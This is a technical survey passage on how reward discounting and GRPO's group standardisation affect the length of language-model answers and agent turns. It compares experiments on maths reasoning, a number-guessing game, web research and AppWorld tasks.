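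Fatemi and colleagues' argument for shortening answers through λ instead of γ depends on the predictions being wrong and on the algorithm averaging its *loss*, the quantity it minimises, over the tokens of an answer. Suppose the network predicts a value of 0.6 throughout an answer that turns out to be correct and earns 1. The only surprise is 0.4, at the last token. With λ = 0.95, the last token scores 0.4, the token 10 places earlier 0.24, and the token 100 places earlier 0.002. The scores add up to about 0.4/(1−λ) = 8 for any answer much longer than 20 tokens. The average is therefore 0.08 per token over 100 tokens but 0.008 over 1,000, so short correct answers get a stronger push.

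When a wrong answer gets a negative reward, the same division makes the average penalty smaller for longer answers. With λ = 1, every token gets the same score, so the average no longer depends on length. But Fatemi and colleagues show that prediction errors then add up over the whole answer, which can make training unstable.

They argue against a γ below 1 because it shortens the horizon and because it makes even perfect predictions differ from token to token, which they expect to make training harder.

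The recommendation also has limits. As the network learns to predict success, the surprise shrinks and so does the pressure on length, whereas the pressure from γ remains. Fatemi and colleagues reply that the predictions tend to stay too low when rewards are positive, because a training penalty holds them near their earlier values. But then the strength of the incentive depends on the size of the network's error, which a designer can't easily set.

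Their evidence for the mechanism is also weaker than it looks. They trained a model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5, and found that the loss fell as answers grew longer. They conclude that minimising the loss makes the answers longer. But the averaging would produce this correlation regardless of why the answers grew.

### How group standardisation cancels the discount

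Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value network. It samples a group of attempts at the same task, then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This *group standardisation* has a surprising effect on discounted rewards.

Suppose every attempt in a group succeeds, and an attempt of K tokens earns γ^K. By the approximation used earlier, this is about 1 − (1−γ)K when γ is close to 1. Let m be the mean length in the group and s the standard deviation of the lengths. The mean reward is then about 1 − (1−γ)m, and the standard deviation of the rewards is about (1−γ)s. The score is

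−(1−γ)(K − m) / ((1−γ)s) = −(K − m)/s

The factor 1−γ has cancelled. The table gives the exact scores for four correct answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens.

| γ | Gap in reward between shortest and longest | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 300 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.348 | +1.65 | −0.06 | −0.68 | −0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.235 | +1.39 | +0.40 | −0.49 | −1.30 |
| 0.9999 | 0.029 | +1.35 | +0.44 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
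| 0.99999 | 0.003 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving γ from 0.9999 to 0.99999 makes the difference in reward ten times smaller but barely changes the scores. At γ = 1, the scores drop to zero. A designer can therefore remove the pressure on length by setting γ to 1, but can't weaken it in these groups by moving γ closer to 1.

The size of the differences in length doesn't matter either. Correct answers of 249, 250, 250 and 251 tokens score +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so one extra token can count as much as 150 did before.

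GRPO's standardisation of rewards undermines the usual reason for choosing a γ very close to 1, which is to put success first and use length only to break ties. Suppose a model can answer in 100 tokens and be right with probability p, or in 400 tokens and always be right. At γ = 0.99999, the short answer has the higher discounted value only if p is above 0.997. But suppose GRPO compares one short answer with one long one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two attempts, standardisation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. The short answer therefore scores +1 and the long one −1 when both are right, and the signs are reversed when the short answer is wrong. On average the short answer scores 2p − 1, so training favours it whenever p is above one half.

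Larger groups are less extreme. With four short and four long answers in each group, training favours the short ones if p is above about 0.75, which is still far below 0.997.

Several papers report the same cancellation for explicit length penalties. *APR* (2026) considers groups in which every answer is correct and the reward is 1 minus β times a measure of surplus length. Standardisation removes β by the same algebra that removes 1−γ here. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that, as a consequence, if 15 of 16 answers earn the maximum reward before the length penalty, some correct answers that are longer than average may score below zero, so training discourages them.

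*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) finds the cancellation in groups of wrong answers with a length penalty. It also claims that the scores grow without limit as the lengths become more alike. This can't be right for the two-answer group in its proof, where the scores are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal. The score per token of difference in length is the quantity that grows without limit. The paper's remedy is to penalise length only in correct answers, as a discounted outcome reward already does. This removes the problem from groups of wrong answers.

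The evidence on whether this amplification is harmful in practice is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation hurts when rewards are noisy and close together, but makes little difference when they are either 0 or 1. Discounted rewards in an all-correct group contain no noise, but they are close together, and the differences may have nothing to do with quality. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies rewards based on the votes of up to 40 people and shows that one person's vote can receive the same score as a unanimous vote. One of its training runs diverged, but another, with a different model and a control on length, did not, so the paper calls the amplification a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

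The cancellation breaks down when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, because the gap between success and failure then dominates the standard deviation, and the pressure on length depends on γ again. For example, a group might contain correct answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens and one wrong answer. At γ = 0.9999, the correct answers score 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. At γ = 0.99999, they all score about 0.58, and the shortest and longest differ by only 0.005. The wrong answer scores −1.73 in both cases, whatever its length. The pressure on length therefore grows as the model improves, because more of its groups are entirely correct.

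The second limit is a small constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. For lengths of 100 to 400 tokens, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.0011 at γ = 0.99999, and a constant of 0.0001 lowers the scores by about 8 per cent. At γ = 0.999999 it lowers them by nearly half, and as γ gets even closer to 1, the pressure fades. How close γ must be for this to happen depends on the constant, which the programmer probably chose without considering length.

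A designer can also avoid the division. Some training methods leave out groups in which every answer is correct, and *APR* relies on one of them, DAPO, to keep β effective. Another option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the spread, as *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does when it assigns credit to individual turns, so 1−γ does not cancel there. With γ = 0.95 per turn, each additional turn reduces by 5 per cent the credit that earlier turns get from later rewards.

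Even without the division, discounting can decide which attempt gets the most credit. In 92 to 94 per cent of the groups in which every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit per turn. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this was true in only 5 to 16 per cent. (They also measured what discounting did to the length and success of the trained agents' attempts.)

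### Changes in length without a discount

Answers can become longer or shorter even at γ = 1, because of how the algorithm averages its loss. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the answer. If a wrong answer scores −1, each token receives −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. GRPO therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, it reinforces the short ones more per token.

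Liu and colleagues made this argument in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and proposed removing the division. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more tokens to add up, so the total push does not shrink. That is true, but if a long and a short answer differ from the first token, the choice between them depends on the push at that token, which the division makes smaller for the long answer. Fatemi and colleagues' own proof that GRPO usually reinforces the shorter of two correct answers more strongly uses the same ratio of lengths.

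They offer a second explanation for why answers grow longer. A negative score lowers the probability of every token in a wrong answer, including the one that ends it, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. A positive score has the opposite effect. Under either explanation, a model should write longer answers when it mostly fails and shorter ones when it mostly succeeds.

Answers can get shorter even when the model never succeeds. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four problems it could not solve, every attempt earned a reward of 0, so every standardised score was also 0. Only a penalty for departing from the original model remained to train it, and its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that shorter answers incur less of this penalty.

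PPO training can shorten a model's answers considerably even when the reward does not depend on length. Fatemi and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on eight maths problems, with rewards that depended only on correctness and format. Its average answer on MATH500 shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84.2 to 81.0 per cent. On a set of science and engineering questions, answers shrank from 2,597 tokens to 821 and accuracy rose from 40.6 to 53.1 per cent. An experiment that trains a model with discounted rewards and finds shorter answers therefore needs a second run with γ = 1 and everything else the same, to check whether the answers would have shortened without discounting.

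## Experiments with discounting in language models

According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, most language models learn from rewards without a discount (γ = 1), and researchers rarely try other values. Developers who want shorter responses usually impose a limit or change the reward. One method in the survey gives no reward to a response that exceeds a token limit, and tightens the limit over successive rounds of training. Another puts a target length in the prompt and penalises responses that don't keep to it. A third raises the penalty when responses run over the target and lowers it when they fall short. Yang and colleagues consider a discount factor below 1 a largely unexplored way to control length, and suggest studying how it interacts with such penalties.

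The few experiments that use a discount seem to have conflicting results. On maths problems, discounting shortened answers by 13 to 43 per cent, mostly with little or no loss of accuracy. On tasks that took dozens of tool calls, removing the discount raised the success rate by up to 17 percentage points.

### Discounting reasoning tokens

Ayoub and colleagues trained models to write out their reasoning on a maths problem and then give an answer. An attempt with K reasoning tokens earns

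γ^K × (correctness reward) + (formatting reward)

Only the correctness reward, which is 1 or 0 before discounting, is discounted. The formatting reward, given for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, keeps its full value however long the attempt is. Ayoub and colleagues note that VERL, a popular training library, discounts both. This would also favor shorter failed attempts, because a wrong answer in the right format would earn more if it came sooner.

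The tokens of the final answer don't count towards K either. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 per cent. The models sometimes left out tags that the marking program needed, or shortened the answer by dropping zeros from a long number.

Two other parts of the method protect the model's ability to reason. First, Ayoub and colleagues penalised each model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, and replaced the copy at regular intervals, so that answers shortened gradually. Second, discounted attempts contain fewer tokens to learn from, so where this mattered, they gave the discounted runs more attempts per problem, or the undiscounted runs fewer, to make the token totals comparable.

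Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B were trained with GRPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, with three random seeds per condition. Qwen2.5 14B and Phi-4 were trained on part of another collection, DeepScaleR, and tested on four other problem sets.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
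| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 217.6 | 170.1 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125.4 | 108.7 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491.3 | 385.0 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328.4 | 257.7 | −22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134.3 | 716.3 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,263.9 | 800.1 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46% | 29.85% | 553.7 | 318.1 | −43% |
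| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,059.9 | 707.6 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00% | 59.50% | 737.5 | 582.3 | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891.4 | 699.6 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.21% | 27.43% | 522.1 | 437.3 | −16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13% | 34.76% | 797.6 | 684.0 | −14% |

The undiscounted models went through the same kind of training, so these differences are in addition to any shortening that training causes at γ = 1. For the two smaller models, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

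The larger models' gains on competition problems were measured on few questions. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain of 5.3 points means it solved fewer than two more problems on average. Ayoub and colleagues averaged over five evaluations of each model, which doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained the model again. They leave open whether shorter reasoning can make a model more accurate.

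They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K with a range of discount factors. Lower values reliably shortened its answers but could reduce accuracy.

### What the choice of γ does to the evidence

Ayoub and colleagues tried several discount factors for each model and dataset. Among the settings whose training accuracy was at least as high as without discounting, they reported the one with the shortest answers. The table therefore excludes any discount factor that lowered training accuracy. The results show that some γ below 1 shortens answers with little or no loss of accuracy, but a designer who fixed γ in advance might not choose such a value.

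The rule also slightly favours the discounted settings. If several discount factors leave the true accuracy unchanged, random variation between runs will still put some slightly above the undiscounted model in training and others slightly below, and the rule discards the ones below. However, Ayoub and colleagues tuned the remaining training settings for the undiscounted model and then reused them for the discounted ones, which probably favoured the undiscounted model.

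The rule can't guarantee accuracy on new problems, so the test scores are still informative, especially for the two larger models, whose test problems mostly came from different collections than their training problems. These models kept their accuracy on the test problems, apart from small losses on OLYMPIAD.

The experiments are a weaker test of the theorem that a γ close enough to 1 puts success first and length second. If such a range of discount factors exists, lowering γ until accuracy starts to fall will always end near its edge. The more informative result is how much shorter the answers were by then. (GRPO's group standardisation also changes the relative weight of success and length, so training didn't maximise exactly the quantity in the theorem.)

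### A guessing game

Other researchers discount by the turn. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of training environments for language-model agents. In one of them, the agent has to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which guesses the middle of the remaining range each time. Counting up from 1 would take 25.5 guesses on average.

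Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on this game with several discount factors. With lower values, the model used fewer turns and approached what they give as the optimum, log₂ 50, or about 5.6. (Perfect play actually averages about 4.9 guesses, because a guess can be right before only one number remains.)

The agent in this game never has to choose between speed and success, because binary search is both the fastest strategy and the most reliable one under any limit on turns. Discounting can therefore do little harm. The result shows that a language model can learn to be efficient from a per-turn discount, but it doesn't show what happens when extra turns make success more likely.

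Liu and colleagues use the game to criticise GRPO. Researchers often apply GRPO to tasks with many turns by treating the whole interaction as a single action, which fixes γ at 1. Liu and colleagues say this removes the incentive to solve problems quickly, and that earlier researchers have instead tuned the maximum number of turns to get efficient behaviour. Their own method computes the discounted return from each turn onwards, then standardises these returns across all turns in a training batch.

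Ma and colleagues cite *GEM* and *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang and Ammanabrolu, as arguing that a γ below 1 is incompatible with group-based training on such tasks. *GEM*, at least, criticizes GRPO for this rather than discounting, and Liu and colleagues respond by dropping GRPO and keeping the discount. Ma and colleagues instead train without a discount so that they can still compare attempts.

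Standard GRPO can still be used with some forms of discounting. Ayoub and colleagues discount the reward of each attempt before GRPO compares the attempts, and the reward could be discounted by the number of turns in the same way. Standard GRPO can't give different credit to different turns of one attempt, but other group-based methods can. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one that computes a discounted return for each turn and normalises the returns of all turns together.

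### Web research with a mild discount

*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao et al., 2025) trained an agent that answers questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. On each turn the agent rewrites a report of its findings. It then continues with only the question, the report and the latest tool result, so its memory doesn't fill up. The agent is based on Qwen3-30B-A3B and was trained with a discount factor of 0.995 per turn.

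In a successful attempt of T turns, turn t receives a reward of γ^(T−t), and every turn of a failed attempt receives 0. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one attempt answers a question in 5 turns and another answers it in 20. The third turn's reward is 0.990 in the short attempt and 0.918 in the long one.

Chen and colleagues present the discount as an incentive for efficiency "without any explicit length penalty". The reward has no separate term for length, but each extra turn still reduces the remaining value of a successful attempt by half a per cent. The discount was also not the only pressure, since attempts in training were limited to 32 turns, partly, they say, to encourage concise research.

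The paper's closest test of the discount compares three versions of the agent on six sets of questions. One learned only from example attempts. The other two had further training, one with standard GSPO, a relative of GRPO, and the other with the discounted version, called EAPO.

| Training | Mean turns per attempt | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 16.45 | 45.5% |
| Examples, then standard GSPO | 19.13 | 48.3% |
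| Examples, then EAPO (γ = 0.995) | 18.04 | 49.1% |

The agent trained with EAPO used 5.7 per cent fewer turns than the one trained with standard GSPO. Both methods made attempts longer than they were before reinforcement learning, but discounting made the increase about two-fifths smaller.

This comparison comes close to isolating γ. EAPO's only other addition is to discard a few training samples so that the rest divide evenly between processors. This removes less than 1 per cent of the data, so it probably had little influence, even if the GSPO run kept those samples. But Chen and colleagues report only one discount factor, so the comparison can't show whether a lower one would have saved more turns or reduced accuracy.

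The small effect may also be due to their choice of questions. They trained on questions that an earlier version of the agent had answered correctly in one to three attempts out of five. With 16 attempts per question, nearly every group would at first have contained failures. As explained earlier, a γ close to 1 puts only mild pressure on length in such mixed groups.

### Tasks across several apps

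Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test of γ, training agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A typical task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and disable the others. A program then checks the final state of the apps, and the task succeeds only if every check passes.

Their method, ProCredit, also runs the checks after every turn in training. The reward for each turn is half the change in the share of checks passed, and a successful attempt receives a further 1 at the end. The method then gives each turn the sum of two scores. One compares the whole attempt with other attempts at the same task, using undiscounted rewards. The other is the return from that turn onwards, minus the average return over all turns of all attempts at the task.

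ProCredit normally uses γ = 1, but Ma and colleagues also tried 0.95 in the turn-level score. They compared the same two values in GiGPO, an earlier method whose default is 0.95. The table gives the percentage of 168 test tasks completed, as the mean and standard deviation of three training runs.

| Model | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
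| Qwen3.5 4B | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 64.5 ± 3.8 | 64.7 ± 5.1 | 66.3 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 72.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 | 57.0 ± 3.3 | 74.4 ± 5.2 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |

Removing the discount from ProCredit raised completion by about 3 points at 4B, 10 at 9B and 13 at 35B. The gain at 4B is not much larger than the spread between discounted runs, and GiGPO showed almost no difference at that size. At 9B and 35B, GiGPO also did clearly better without the discount. With the discount, ProCredit did worse than plain GRPO, although it had more information about progress.

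Discounting made the agents faster. At γ = 0.95, ProCredit's attempts were 9 per cent shorter than GRPO's with the 4B model and 20 per cent shorter with the 9B model. At γ = 1, they were about as long as GRPO's.

Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call a *length tax*. It extends the reduction in return from a pause, derived earlier for a single goal reward, to tasks with several rewards. An extra turn that leaves the apps unchanged lowers the credit of each earlier turn by 1−γ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come.

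An extra turn discounts later rewards by the same factor whatever the agent does with it. Looking up how an app works or confirming that a change went through doesn't change the apps, so it passes no checks and earns nothing directly. If the only remaining reward is for success, such a turn is worth taking only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1/0.95, or about 1.053. An agent with an 80 per cent chance would have to raise it above 84.2 per cent.

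### Which tasks suffered

Ma and colleagues sorted the test tasks into three levels of difficulty by how often GRPO solved them. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from their figures. It multiplies each success rate by 0.95^T, where T is the mean number of turns, and gives the change from the model trained at γ = 1 to the one trained at γ = 0.95.

| Model | Difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 | Approximate change in discounted value |
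|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% | +15% |
| 4B | Medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% | +13% |
| 4B | Hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% | +11% |
| 9B | Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% | +5% |
| 9B | Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% | −1% |
| 9B | Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% | −27% |

Discounting lowered success rates most on medium and hard tasks, and it halved the 9B model's success rate on hard tasks. Ma and colleagues write that success on easy tasks hardly changed, which is true of the 4B model but not of the 9B model, whose success rate on those tasks fell by 6.6 points.

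Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removes turns that the harder tasks require. Their figures fit this explanation, but they did not examine which turns disappeared. The larger reduction in turns on hard tasks with the 9B model could also mean that the agent gave up sooner on tasks it would have failed anyway.

The last column suggests that the two models lost accuracy for partly different reasons. At 4B, the discounted agent succeeded less often but saved enough time to score higher on the discounted measure, as an agent that maximises discounted reward should. At 9B, it did worse on hard tasks even by that measure. A preference for speed can't fully explain this result, so discounting probably also made training less effective. The calculation uses the mean length of attempts and ignores the progress rewards, so it is only a rough guide.

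The average that ProCredit subtracts from every turn's return could help explain why the discounted runs varied so much at 35B. If all attempts at a task succeed in 24 turns, and progress rewards are left aside, the return at γ = 0.95 is 0.31 at the first turn and 1 at the last, with an average of 0.59. The first 13 turns then get negative scores and the rest get positive ones, although every attempt succeeded. In principle this doesn't favour one action over another, because the offset on a given turn is the same whatever the agent does, but it adds noise.

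Ma and colleagues also tried discounting only in groups where every attempt succeeded, so that discounting should only favour quicker success. The 4B model's completion rate was 71.7 per cent, about the same as without a discount. The 9B and 35B models' rates were 73.6 and 74.3 per cent, both more than 4 points lower than without a discount. A likely explanation is that the agents learned to take fewer turns on tasks they could already do, and then did the same on tasks that needed more.

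This may partly explain why the damage grew with model size, since a stronger model produces more groups in which every attempt succeeds. But at 35B, most of the loss came from discounting in the other groups.

### Why the results differ

These studies used different models, tasks and algorithms, so comparing them cannot establish why discounting harmed some agents and not others. The explanations below are inferences from the reported figures.

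The most likely explanation is the total discount over an attempt. The discount factors 0.995 and 0.95 are numerically close, but their effects differ greatly over dozens of turns. The table applies each to a typical attempt, using the 9B model trained at γ = 1 for AppWorld.

| Task | γ per turn | Mean turns | Value at the start of a reward of 1 for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 0.995 | 18 | 0.91 |
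| AppWorld, easy | 0.95 | 16 | 0.43 |
| AppWorld, medium | 0.95 | 22 | 0.33 |
| AppWorld, hard | 0.95 | 31 | 0.20 |

By the exchange rate derived earlier, an agent with γ = 0.995 would give up at most 2.5 per cent of its successes to save 5 turns, while an agent with γ = 0.95 would give up to 23 per cent. From these figures, one would expect a small effect in web research and a large one in AppWorld. If Ma and colleagues had used 0.995, a success on a hard task would still have been worth about 0.86 at the start. They tested only 0.95 and 1, so their results don't rule out a milder discount.

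Ayoub and colleagues don't state the discount factors behind their main results, so their total discount is unknown. Their selection rule limited it indirectly by rejecting any γ that lowered accuracy in training. Ma and colleagues instead took 0.95 from GiGPO, which, they note, had adopted it without testing alternatives. If success in training fell along with success in testing, Ayoub and colleagues' rule would have rejected 0.95 for all three sizes of ProCredit. Ayoub and colleagues looked for the strongest discount that does no visible harm, while Ma and colleagues measured the harm done by a conventional value.

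The effect of discounting may also depend on whether it is applied to tokens or turns. A model can often remove tokens by writing the same reasoning in fewer words. A turn usually brings new information from a tool or changes the environment, so removing one is more likely to remove a necessary step. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also discounted turns and average accuracy did not fall.

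The effect of a discount also depends on whether hard tasks take longer than easy ones. In AppWorld, hard tasks took nearly twice as many turns, so a discount strong enough to matter on easy tasks was severe on hard ones. In the guessing game, all numbers are roughly equally hard to find, and a good strategy finds any of them within 6 guesses.

Web research shows a faint sign of the same pattern. Chen and colleagues' agent wrote the most on BrowseComp and its Chinese version, BrowseComp-zh, at about 376,000 and 81,000 tokens per question, compared with around 30,000 on each of the other four sets of questions. The discounted agent was less accurate than the undiscounted one on BrowseComp (37.3 against 38.3 per cent) and BrowseComp-zh (45.2 against 45.6 per cent), but matched or beat it on the other four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

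A mild discount still lets an agent work for a long time when the task requires it. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 turns on a sample of BrowseComp questions, accuracy rose steeply and the agent took 80 turns on average. A success after 80 turns is still worth 0.67 at the start with γ = 0.995, but would be worth less than 0.02 with γ = 0.95.

When rewards are discounted per token, a γ that is safe for short answers may be too low for a model that reasons at length. In Ayoub and colleagues' experiments, the longest answers averaged about 1,260 tokens before discounting. The small reasoning model that Fatemi and colleagues measured used about 7,500 tokens for its correct answers to AIME problems. A discount that takes 10 per cent off the reward after 1,260 tokens would take 47 per cent off after 7,500.
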